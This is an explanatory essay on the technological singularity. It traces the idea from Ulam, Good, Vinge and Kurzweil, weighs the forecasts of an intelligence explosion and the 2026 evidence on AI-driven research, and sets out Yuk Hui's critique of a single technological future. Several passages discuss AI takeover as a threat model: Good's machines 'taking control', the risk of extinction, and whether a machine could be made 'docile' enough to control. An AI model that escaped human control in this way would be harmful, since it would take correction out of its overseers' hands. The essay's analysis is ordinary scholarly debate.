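# The Technological Singularity as an Imagined Endpoint of Technology, and the Critiques That Call It Depoliticising

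## What is meant by a technological singularity

The technological singularity is a supposed future point at which technical progress, above all in artificial intelligence (AI), becomes so fast that it ends human affairs as people know them or changes them beyond prediction. The word comes from mathematics, and two mathematicians were discussing the future in these terms by the 1950s. Science-fiction writers and futurists later adopted it. Since 2025, the heads of some of the largest AI companies have used it to describe the present.

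Some opponents of the idea dispute the forecast. Others, including the philosopher Yuk Hui, object to the underlying view of technology, in which every society develops along the same path towards the same destination. Several of these critics call the story depoliticising because, they argue, it leads people who believe it to treat political choices as fate. Both objections are hard to judge without knowing which singularity is in dispute, because writers have used the name for at least three different claims.

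### How the idea grew

In the memoir *John von Neumann* (1958), published the year after the Hungarian-American mathematician and computer pioneer died, his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation between them about "the ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam's sentence is the only record of the conversation, and it doesn't mention thinking machines or make clear which of the two men used the word "singularity". The American inventor Ray Kurzweil later quoted the sentence as von Neumann's own words in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Just before that sentence in the memoir, Ulam reports that von Neumann also worried about a different future, in which humanity lost interest in science and "entirely different things may occupy the human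 mind".

"Essential" has an exact meaning in mathematics. The function 1/x has a simple kind of singularity at zero, where its size grows without limit as x approaches zero. The function e^(1/x), where x may be a complex number, has an essential singularity there. It has no limit, finite or infinite, as x approaches zero, and in any neighbourhood of zero, however small, it comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. Ulam may have meant nothing so precise, but later writing on the singularity uses both pictures, a quantity that grows without limit and behaviour that follows no pattern, sometimes in the same book.

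The part of the singularity idea that concerns thinking machines came from Britain. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) recounts that in 1951 Alan Turing expected such machines to soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. The statistician I. J. Good, who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, supplied a mechanism. His *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) describes an "explosion" that would follow once a machine could design a better machine. Good thought it would end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled things, so the important task was to give them the aim of serving people.

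Six years later, Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) set out the full argument. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough" to tell people how to control it.

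James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, complains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that writers frequently leave out Good's condition. Even *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*, a page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, omits it and changes Good's "need" to "will", calling the machine the last invention that mankind "will ever make". Critics who attack an unconditional promise of deliverance are therefore attacking something weaker than Good's argument. Good is partly to blame, because he repeated the line about the last invention without the condition in his own conclusions, some forty-five pages after he had included it.

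The condition makes the sentence much less optimistic. Good did not know how to control such a machine and expected that people would have to ask the machine itself. He suggested that it would be worth a million times as much to the world as the economist John Maynard Keynes, whose value one estimate had put at £100,000 million or more, but added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine might do harm rather than good. By 1998 he had decided that the sign was negative. The 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. In a biographical note that Barrat found among his papers, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would stop anyone from preventing a takeover by machines.

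Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, recast the argument as a prediction of a specific event, which he called the singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He named four routes: a computer that wakes up, a network that wakes up, people joined so closely to computers that they count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Any of these would bring the world to a point where existing models are useless and "a new reality rules". He reported that science-fiction writers had been the first to feel this, as "an opaque wall across the future". He also noted that von Neumann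 seemed to have had ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity and thought that without it there would only be a glut of technical riches.

Kurzweil popularised the singularity and made it something to look forward to. He argues that each advance in an information technology makes the next one easier, so that power per dollar grows exponentially, and he calls this the law of accelerating returns. In 2005 he predicted that a machine would be able to pass as human in a text conversation by 2029, and that the singularity would come in 2045, when people will have merged with AI and multiplied their intelligence many millions of times over. He repeated both dates in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), where he adds that the word "singularity" is a metaphor. He expects growth to stay finite, and chose the term because people with present-day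 minds cannot comprehend such a radical shift.

Good's ultraintelligent machine is roughly what people now call a superintelligence, an artificial system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Vinge distinguished a weak form, a human-like mind running very fast, from a strong form that thinks better as well as faster. He suggested that a thousand years of thought by a speeded-up dog might contain no human insight. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower bar, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work that people do, but definitions differ. Kurzweil uses the conversation test, and argues that a machine able to pass it will have to hide abilities far beyond the best humans in most fields, so for him AGI already includes a large part of superintelligence. If the standard is routine office work, a machine could count as AGI but be no use at AI research,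 and Good's chain of machines designing better machines would never start. Conversely, a system that excelled at designing AI and little else might start the chain without meeting anybody's definition of AGI.

### Acceleration, horizon, explosion

The term "technological singularity" covers three claims. The first, acceleration, is that technical change keeps speeding up along a steady curve. The second, the horizon, is that there is a point past which people now living cannot predict. The third, the explosion, is I. J. Good's mechanism, in which AI systems design better AI systems and each round comes faster than the last.

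Any of them can hold without the others. The price of computing is an example of acceleration alone. By Kurzweil's figures, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he was finishing his 2024 book as in 2005, after inflation. But human engineers produced that improvement, and people in 2005, including Kurzweil, could foresee much of the world that came of it.

Vinge's scenario of a network that wakes up gives only a horizon, a point beyond which people cannot predict the future. The network might wake up just once, by accident, in a decade when technology in general was standing still, and the new mind might never build another. If people can predict a superhuman mind no better than a rabbit can predict people, the future would still be as opaque as if a long acceleration had come first or a chain of successors had followed.

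Good's lecture of 1959 has an explosion without a horizon. He thought he could say quite a lot about what would come after, including what the result would depend on. In a chapter from 1962 that Barrat quotes, he even expected the machines to offer "useful political and economic suggestions", which people would need in order to cope with the overpopulation and unemployment that the machines had caused. His argument does not rest on a long-run trend either. It needs one machine good enough at designing machines, whatever the rest of technology happens to be doing. (Whether such a chain would speed up or fizzle out is a question about returns to research effort, and a hard one.)

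Acceleration and the horizon are separable ideas, and they also conflict. People who believe in acceleration forecast by extending a curve, while the horizon is the claim that extending curves stops working at the singularity. One can try to hold both by trusting the curve only up to that point. Vinge did roughly this when he used the trend in hardware to set his window of dates and admitted that he had only analogies for the aftermath. Kurzweil keeps forecasting past the singularity. He predicts that by the end of the century, more than fifty years after it, the non-biological part of human intelligence will be "trillions of trillions of times more powerful" than an unaided mind, and that intelligence will eventually spread through the universe. He says the rupture will exist only for people who have declined enhancement, since everyone else will become intelligent fast enough to keep up.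 For enhanced people, the horizon would therefore keep receding as their intelligence grew.

A defender might answer that broad quantities can stay predictable when daily life does not, as one can forecast a city's population without knowing its fashions. This is reasonable, but it abandons most of what "singularity" was supposed to mean. Someone who can forecast the amount of intelligence in 2099 but not how people will use it has no grounds for calling the result good or bad. Yet Kurzweil writes that by 2045 people will transform life on earth "profoundly for the better" if they meet the challenges along the way, and that their survival is in question if they fail.

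The exponential curve poses a separate problem, because no point on it is special. From any point, the past looks flat and the future steep. The "knee of the curve", where the trend becomes noticeable, depends on the scale of the graph. In 2005 Kurzweil thought the world was just reaching the knee. In 2024 he wrote that the sharply steepening part had begun in the early 2020s.

The three claims may share a name by design or out of habit. *The Prophet*, a New Republic review of Kurzweil's 2024 book, suggests design, calling his singularity "somewhat hard to pin down by design". Habit may explain the shared name equally well. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes Good's intelligence explosion and notes that later authors have called it the singularity, citing Vinge and Kurzweil together. Yudkowsky and his colleagues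 worried about the explosion and did not share Kurzweil's optimism, yet they worked at what was then the Singularity Institute.

### One event, one date, one humanity

Whichever claim they start from, writers tend to describe the future as a single event with a single date, or at least a single window. Vinge's four routes involve quite different technologies, with different owners and different victims, but they all lead to the Singularity. Kurzweil defined the singularity as "a future period", but he often writes of it as an event, and the Los Angeles Times reviewer wrote in *Futurist Sees Machines, Humans Merging in 2045* that it "will happen in 2045". The date is odd even on Kurzweil's own terms. He picked the time at which the computing hardware produced would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today, but the research group AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity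 is Near*, could not see why the changes he expects in the early 2030s would not be disruption enough.

These accounts also present humanity as a single group moving toward the singularity. Kurzweil writes of its "millennia-long march toward the Singularity", now a sprint, and reports that "we have kept on schedule". In this telling, all earlier history is preparation for the event. Vinge lists the automation of higher and higher jobs among the symptoms of its approach. His list treats unemployment, long a subject of political dispute over who loses work and who pays for it, as a sign of how close the singularity is.

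Neither man does this consistently. Vinge repeats a reviewer's warning that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", which would divide humanity into at least two groups. He also wavers on whether the singularity is inevitable. He argues that it will come if it can, even if every government fears it, because whoever bans an advance merely lets a rival have it first. A few pages later, he writes that "we are the initiators", free to set the starting conditions. His argument for inevitability, like Good's in 1998, is about rivalry between states and firms, so it can be disputed on political grounds.

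Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, combines all three claims in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), an essay he posted on his blog that June. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", he writes, referring to the boundary of a black hole, from inside which nothing returns. He calls the tools his industry has built "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", an early form of the explosion, and describes technical progress as climbing "one smooth curve". Yet he still describes life beyond the event horizon, with people in the 2030s loving their families and swimming in lakes. Fortune (2025) took him to mean that AI had begun to improve itself, though he had written that today's tools are not the same as a system rewriting its own code unaided.

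In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Altman was offering comfort when "the default is for everything to be not fine". Their disagreement is about how the event turns out, which people can debate at length without asking whether there will be a single event.

By 2026, discussion had turned to where humanity stood in relation to the singularity. Altman said in July that "we are now in the singularity", though he still described a single exponential with no decisive tipping point. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that the singularity had begun that year. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity". They disagree about how far humanity has got, but all take for granted that technology follows a single path and that humanity moves along it as one.

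Altman leaves the public real political questions about the terms on which superintelligence arrives, but not the question of whether to build it. He wants it to be cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country", within broad bounds that society has to set.

### Three kinds of criticism

One objection to all this is that the forecast is false, because progress will slow or because the explosion will not happen, or will not happen by 2045. Another is that the story has bad effects on the people who believe it, for instance by persuading them that there is nothing left to decide. A third is that it serves particular interests, such as those of companies that need investors to think superintelligence is near.

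Whether a forecast is true, whether it does harm and whether someone profits from it are separate questions. An accurate prognosis can lead a patient to give up a treatment that would have helped, and fear of an intelligence explosion that never comes could lead governments to adopt sensible safety rules. Altman's company stands to gain if people believe his predictions, which is a reason to check them against other evidence, but his motives are not evidence about what the machines will do. Good had no such company in 1998 and was just as sure that the machines would take over. A story can also profit a company without hurting anyone else, or discourage people from acting without profiting anyone.

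These claims also require different evidence. Testing the forecast takes data on computing, research and growth. Testing the charge that belief in the singularity has bad effects takes a comparison of how believers and other people behave, and testing the charge that the idea serves particular interests means tracing who gains money and influence from it. Proof that a laboratory had raised billions by invoking the singularity would not show whether the forecast for 2045 is right. Similarly, if computing power were about to level off, we still wouldn't know whether the story had made anyone give up on politics.

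## How strong the forecast of an intelligence explosion is

The criticism that singularity talk presents political choices as fate is harder to defend if an intelligence explosion really is inevitable. Whether it is depends largely on two opposing effects. Better AI makes AI research easier, but each discovery tends to make the remaining ones harder to find. An intelligence explosion requires the first effect to outweigh the second for long enough to matter.

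### Growth that reaches infinity

Exponential growth, fast as it is, has no singularity. A quantity x that grows in proportion to its own size follows the equation dx/dt = a·x. Its doubling time never changes, and x has a finite value at every date, however distant. A singularity in the mathematical sense needs growth that responds more than proportionally to size:

dx/dt = a·x^p, with p greater than 1

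Each doubling then takes less time than the one before, in a constant ratio, and the shrinking intervals add up to a finite total. If x starts at x₀, it becomes infinite at time

t = x₀^(1−p) / (a(p − 1))

Suppose x starts at 1, a is 0.05, p is 1.5 and time runs in years. By the formula, x becomes infinite at 1/(0.05 × 0.5), or year 40. After ten years x has reached 1.8, while an exponential that started at the same 5% a year would have reached 1.6 or 1.7, so the two would be hard to tell apart in slightly noisy data. By year 30 x is 16 and the exponential is 4.5, and by year 39 they are 1,600 and 7. If p were 0.5 instead, x would reach only 4 by year 40, and its percentage growth rate would fall throughout.

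According to Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, most models of an intelligence explosion have growth that is faster than exponential and approaches infinity at a finite date. In the model in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the first doubling of intelligence takes 7.5 months. Less than eleven months later the system is a thousand times as intelligent as it was at the start, and at month 18 the curve goes to infinity. No physical quantity becomes infinite, so actual growth would have to depart from such a curve before that date. A forecast based on one of these models is therefore only as good as its account of how far growth gets before then.

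### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* with the title *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They had fitted a curve to estimates of world population over some two thousand years:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The curve belongs to the family above, with p very close to 2, and it goes to infinity late in 2026. The reasoning was that people cooperate, so a larger population is better at overcoming natural limits and grows faster per head as well as in total.

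The curve gives 2.8 billion people for 1960, close to the real figure of about 3 billion. Real population then ran slightly ahead of the curve for three decades. By 2020 the curve gives 26.6 billion, but the real figure was about 7.8 billion. The world held roughly 8.3 billion people on the day itself.

To stay on the curve, population had to grow by 1.5% a year in 1960 and by 14% a year in 2020. The actual rate peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and had halved by 2020. Parents chose to have smaller families as fewer children died, girls stayed in school longer and contraception spread. Knowledge and wealth kept growing, but they no longer sped up population growth, so the feedback loop ended. Someone who looked only at total population could have believed in the curve until about 1990, though the growth rate had already been falling for twenty years.

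Thorstad argues that a period of accelerating growth is no evidence that the acceleration will last. Population growth is an imperfect comparison for AI, because AI companies deliberately reinvest their gains in AI research, whereas families never set out to maximise population. But reinvestment is a decision that companies or governments can change.

### From Kurzweil's curves to Chalmers's premises

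Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns starts from the same kind of feedback. Any single technology follows an S-shaped curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then levelling off as it nears its limits. Kurzweil argues that the approaching limit creates pressure to find a replacement, and that successive S-curves form one long exponential. His main example is computing, in which he counts five paradigms since the 1890s, from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. In a 2001 essay he added that the rate of exponential growth also rises, because a profitable technology attracts more money and people.

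Even that "double exponential" is finite at every date, so the law gives no singularity in the mathematical sense. The law is also an observed pattern with a loose explanation. Five replacements arrived in time, but the law does not guarantee a sixth. The chart tracks computing power per dollar, which is only an input to intelligence. Thorstad notes that the best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in step with hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, and it is hard to say what that would mean.

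The philosopher David Chalmers did without curves. *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) turns Good's argument into three premises and a conclusion:

1. Before long, there will be AI at the human level.
2. If there is, AI that surpasses every human will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI of that sort, superintelligence will follow soon after.
4. So there will be superintelligence before too long.

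Each line of the argument is qualified by "absent defeaters". Defeaters include disasters, but also people's unwillingness to build such systems and active efforts to prevent them. The timing is also loose, since "before long" can mean centuries and "soon after" can mean decades.

For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a physical system that people could in principle emulate, and that evolution produced it without foresight, so intelligent designers should be able to build something comparable. The second premise assumes that people will probably reach human-level AI by an extendible method, one that gives better results when they put more into it. Current methods fit this description well because they improve with more computing power and data. Both premises look much stronger now than in 2010.

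The forecast of an explosion depends on the third premise, which rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine that is 10% better can design a successor that is 10% better again, the improvement can continue indefinitely at the same rate. But the gains might shrink. Walsh (2016) points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that if each generation improves by only half as much as the last, even an endless series of improvements will never take the system past double its original intelligence.

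Proportionality also does not determine the pace. If the first generation takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the infinite series ends in four years, but if every generation takes two years, the result is ordinary exponential growth.

Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis is slight. He observes that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person meant that Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single example from the very start of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. It also conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Chalmers himself called the thesis perhaps the most promising place to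 resist his argument, and in 2012 he regretted that none of his many commentators had concentrated on it.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad grants that AI may approach human intelligence and directs his five objections only at the growth in intelligence that is supposed to follow. The most important objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, so that the easiest fish are caught first. Drug companies won more than forty approvals per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Keeping transistor counts doubling every two years took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. He argues that the difficulty lies in the problems and not in the researchers, so handing the work to machines won't remove it.

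The evidence for diminishing returns is strong, but it doesn't yet show that an intelligence explosion would stall. Over those 43 years transistor counts doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times, or roughly five doublings of transistors for each doubling of effort. If doubling the number of transistors had also doubled the research effort, effort would have grown much faster than difficulty and progress would have accelerated. AI systems, unlike transistors, increasingly do research. Whether diminishing returns would stall an explosion therefore depends on how they compare with the growth in research effort that AI systems themselves supply.

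The chip figures count heavily against Bostrom. He expresses the rate of improvement as optimisation power (the amount and quality of design effort) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). His 18-month curve assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, and he supports this with a scenario in which capacity doubles every 18 months under constant effort. Thorstad is right that the effort put into improving chips was far from constant, so the curve loses its main support.

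His objection about bottlenecks is also sound, but limited. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit and the remaining tenth not at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Even so, a tenfold acceleration of AI research would be a very large event. He adds that energy, factories and the laws of physics also set limits. These constraints rule out infinite growth, which hardly anyone defends, but they leave open how distant the limits are.

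Another objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the inputs people have been increasing. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains. But whether gains look linear depends on the scale used to measure them. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo scale, on which every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady climb in rating is an exponential climb in the odds of winning. Intelligence has no natural unit that would settle whether its growth is linear or exponential. The feedback loop depends on how much research a system gets done.

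Thorstad also holds that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. He applies this to the claim that machine intelligence will grow until it exceeds human intelligence by several orders of magnitude. The objection succeeds there but has less force against smaller claims. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a response to recent philosophical criticism, concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but argues that self-improvement could still change AI systems' capabilities quickly enough to matter for safety.

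### The returns to research

Recent models of automated AI research use one number, r, to weigh research effort against the rising difficulty of making progress. It is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used r in a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought to argue that AI could set off an intelligence explosion by improving software, with no additional chips.

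In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) model software S as growing at a rate proportional to R^λ·S^(1−β). R is research input, λ is below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. When AI supplies the labour and computing power stays fixed, R grows as S^α. Software then follows the earlier equation, dS/dt = a·S^p, with p = 1 + λα − β, so p exceeds 1 exactly when r = λα/β exceeds 1.

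They reach their central estimate of r in steps:

| Consideration | Running estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Past gains in the efficiency of training computer-vision models | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No new, larger hardware whose easy gains researchers can pick | 1.7 |
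| Returns worsen as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

Only the top row comes directly from data on research effort and results. Without the adjustment in the second row, the chain would end well below 1. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

At their central values, p is about 1.05, barely above the threshold. They also assume that full automation initially makes software progress eight times faster. With those figures, software would improve infinitely in about eleven months if nothing stopped it. The model therefore caps the total improvement at between a millionfold and ten-quadrillionfold, and r falls as software approaches the cap. At the central values, r drops below 1 after six or seven doublings, which ends the acceleration. Allowing for uncertainty in every input, they put the chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year at about 60%, and of more than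 ten years at about 20%.

The dispute over whether r is above 1 may matter less than it seems. With r at 0.9 and the other values unchanged, progress slows from the first day, but the equations still give about seventeen doublings of software in the first year, compared with four at the recent pace. Most of that comes from the assumed eightfold jump. A commenter on the LessWrong posting of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* complained that half the inputs for the jump come from asking five laboratory employees to guess, and worried that readers would mistake the formal presentation for evidence. The criticism is fair, and Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the specific numbers.

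Good data are scarce. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, find that estimates of r for several branches of AI range from below 1 to above it, and that the usual measures of research effort, such as counts of published papers, leave out ideas from other fields.

It is also unclear whether clever researchers can make up for a shortage of computers on which to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) considers two possibilities. If thinking and computing power can largely replace each other, the loop of AI improving AI can keep running. If research needs both in roughly fixed proportions, a million additional AI researchers will have to wait for the same machines. The paper's data did not settle which is correct.

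### The evidence in late 2026

Those models describe a laboratory in which AI does all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop could already sustain itself with people still involved. They measure AI ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each point gained raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers estimated in spring 2026 that AI had made them four times as productive, over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. That is about 9% per point, below the threshold.

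The 9% could be too high or too low. The fourfold figure is a self-estimate and very likely too high. In a 2025 trial by the evaluation group METR, experienced programmers believed AI tools had sped them up when the tools had slowed them down. But 9% is an average since February 2025. If the whole gain had come in the second half of those 16 points, the recent figure would be about 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

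In an October report accompanying its model Gemini 4 Argon, Google DeepMind looked for acceleration in its own work and found none that it could distinguish from chance. The Russian technology site iXBT (2026) reports in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* that AI was writing more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed human work. An internal index built from 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but this apparent speed-up of about 30% was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power. The report is good evidence that no explosion was under way by the autumn, but a modest acceleration could easily go undetected in half a year of data.

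Six weeks later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in its models' abilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Google had released three more models by then, so something may have changed. Even if nothing had, the two statements could both be true, because AI can do a large share of the work behind each advance without making advances come faster if that work has become harder. The October measurements deserve more weight because the interview gave no figure for the size of the effect, as the Hong Kong site unwire.hk (2026) observed in *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升*.

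There is also some evidence that AI is improving at judgement, which many people had expected to remain a human bottleneck. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic compared the decisions of Claude models and human researchers during AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models released in 2025. Better judgement could also ease the computing bottleneck, because a researcher who chooses experiments better needs fewer machines. But Anthropic was assessing its own models, and a win rate does not measure how much better the winning decisions were.

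These findings have made several confident claims from 2025 out of date. El Louadi (2025) wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that recursive self-improvement had no current impact, and endorsed the view that humans controlled everything relevant "at every stage". A year later, AI writes most of the code at leading laboratories and makes some research decisions better than human researchers do. Anthropic has also had AI agents carry out an open-ended safety project. According to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*, two human researchers made modest progress on the problem in about a week, while the agents nearly solved it in 800 cumulative hours.

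El Louadi also took shrinking yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, as a sign of diminishing returns. That argument was weak from the start, because gains on a test with a maximum score must shrink as models approach it. His central observation has held up better, since nobody has yet shown an AI system improving itself over many rounds without human involvement, and AI companies are still paying for progress with rapidly growing budgets.

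If an acceleration does come, it may be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues expect it sooner in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, than in the economy as a whole. AI could then improve its own algorithms very quickly while much of ordinary life changed at a more familiar speed. This would be a kind of intelligence explosion, but it would fall well short of the end of human affairs.

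All of these forecasts also take some decisions for granted. Davidson and Houlden's scenario assumes that the company never pauses to understand its systems, make them safe or check the legal risk. Chalmers excluded efforts at prevention by definition. Cunningham and colleagues count political resistance among the things that could stop an acceleration even where it is technically possible. In a current example, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

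## Yuk Hui's argument against a single technological future

The philosopher Yuk Hui rejects the belief that technology can develop in only one direction, which people can hold even if they expect the intelligence explosion to stall. Hui studied computer engineering and philosophy in Hong Kong and London, and now holds a chair at Erasmus University Rotterdam. He mainly disputes the idea that every society is heading for the singularity, and says less about whether machines will outthink people.

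The steps of his argument lie scattered across a decade of essays and books. Put in order, they are:

1. Modern technology took shape in Europe and carries European assumptions about knowledge and nature, above all that nature is a stock of resources to calculate and use.
2. War, colonisation and trade spread this technology to the rest of the world and put all societies on one time-axis, with European modernity as the measure of who is ahead and who is behind.
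3. The technological singularity is the imagined end of that axis.
4. Technology has a universal dimension, but it has others too. What people make, and what for, also depends on where they live and how they picture the cosmos.
5. So other technological futures are possible.
6. The single future is leading towards war and ecological ruin.
7. So people should refuse it and turn modern technology in other directions.

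Hui treats the singularity as a story about where history is going, so his argument does not depend directly on whether the forecast is true. In *On the Unhappy Consciousness of Neoreactionaries*, Hui (2017) wrote that people need not completely reject the possibility of superintelligence but should resist "surrendering to a destiny predefined by technological development". Hui (2023) was more dismissive in *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines*, where he called the singularity a myth that does harm when people present it as near. His reason was that machines reflect in a purely formal way, which is not enough for dealing with content. That reason looks weaker now that AI makes some research decisions better than human researchers do, but little else in his argument depends on it.

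### Enframing and the global time-axis

The idea that modern technology carries a view of nature comes from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. Hui (2016) explains in *The Question Concerning Technology in China* that Heidegger, in a 1953 lecture, called the essence of modern technology "enframing" (*Gestell*). This essence is not itself technological. It is a relation to the world in which everything becomes "standing-reserve", a stock that people can measure, calculate and exploit. Heidegger's example was a power station that turns the Rhine into a supplier of water pressure. *For a Planetary Thinking* (Hui, 2020) gives the more recent example of food couriers on bicycles. The delivery platform monitors couriers and punishes them for missing their quotas, so they risk traffic accidents to keep up, and damage to their bicycles makes them more miserable than damage to their bodies.

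Hui accepts this diagnosis but thinks Heidegger ignored most of the world. Heidegger compared modern technology with ancient Greek craft, which he understood as bringing something forth, and allowed for no other kind of technology. *Cosmotechnics as Cosmopolitics* (Hui, 2017) quotes a note from Heidegger's private notebooks in which he predicts that China will become "free" for technology only if communism comes to power there. Hui takes him to mean that the Chinese would then be completely unable to resist technology.

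Hui's history of how modern technology spread is largely about power. The French anthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan compared a people's technical milieu to a membrane between the group and the outside world. After losing two Opium Wars in the mid-nineteenth century, China could no longer maintain such a membrane and modernised in a rush. Japan modernised so thoroughly that it beat Russia in the war of 1904–5. In 1931 the German writer Oswald Spengler complained that the "white" peoples had blundered by teaching everybody else what they knew.

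Hui (2019), in *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?*, draws two consequences. Europe lost its monopoly, but European modernity also became the measure by which every civilisation places itself in time. He calls this the global time-axis. The technology on it is homogeneous, meaning that there is one line of development, which societies follow faster or slower. A country that overtakes the leader is still on the same line. Hui (2025), in *On the Recurrence of Neoreactionaries*, wrote soon after a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had shocked the West, and argued that East and West were developing "the same plan, the same technology". (He offers no measurements, and whether AI systems are in fact becoming more alike is a separate question.)

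This history is broadly right, but it oversimplifies the beginning. Paper and gunpowder came to Europe from China, so the industrial technology that Europeans exported in the nineteenth century already had mixed origins. It is less certain that European assumptions about nature spread with the machines. A government can buy battleships because its neighbour has them without sharing the shipbuilder's philosophy. Hui's answer draws on the British historian Arnold Toynbee, who observed that East Asian countries turned Europeans away in the sixteenth century, when the Europeans brought their religion as well as their technology. Three centuries later, the same countries let the technology in because they took it for a neutral force that their own thought could master.

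Hui regards that as naive. He is probably right that machines require more than governments expect, since a railway needs timetables, engineers and schools to train the engineers. But passengers can keep to a timetable without coming to see nature as a stock of resources.

Hui writes that this axis is moving towards "an apocalyptic end", and offers the singularity, the intelligence explosion and superintelligence as versions of that end. The description fits Kurzweil's picture of humanity advancing to the singularity on schedule, but not I. J. Good's argument, which doesn't depend on a theory of world history. If a laboratory built Good's machine, societies that had never accepted the global time-axis would also have to live with the consequences, and might have little time left to develop alternatives. Hui's argument therefore depends on the forecast more than it first appears to.

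### Cosmotechnics and the butcher's knife

To make room for other technologies, Hui sets up what Kant called an antinomy, a pair of contradictory claims that both seem well supported. The thesis is that technology is universal, because people everywhere store memories outside their heads and use tools to relieve their bodies of work. The antithesis is that technology is not universal, because particular cosmologies enable and limit it, so there are many technologies.

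Hui resolves the conflict by treating universality as one dimension of technology among several. Technology is comparable to language in this respect, since every human society has a language but people always speak a particular one. Hui calls technology in this local sense cosmotechnics, which he defines as "the unification of the cosmos and the moral through technical activities". Cultures differ in what they consider moral, how they picture the cosmos and how making things brings the two together.

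Part of the idea comes from anthropology. Philippe Descola distinguishes four ways in which societies relate humans to nature. Only one, which he calls naturalism and associates with the modern West, opposes culture to nature and gives culture mastery over it. Hui agrees that there are several natures in this sense, but complains that the anthropologists neglect technology. He also thinks that modern technology has changed the world too much for anyone to restore an indigenous view of nature.

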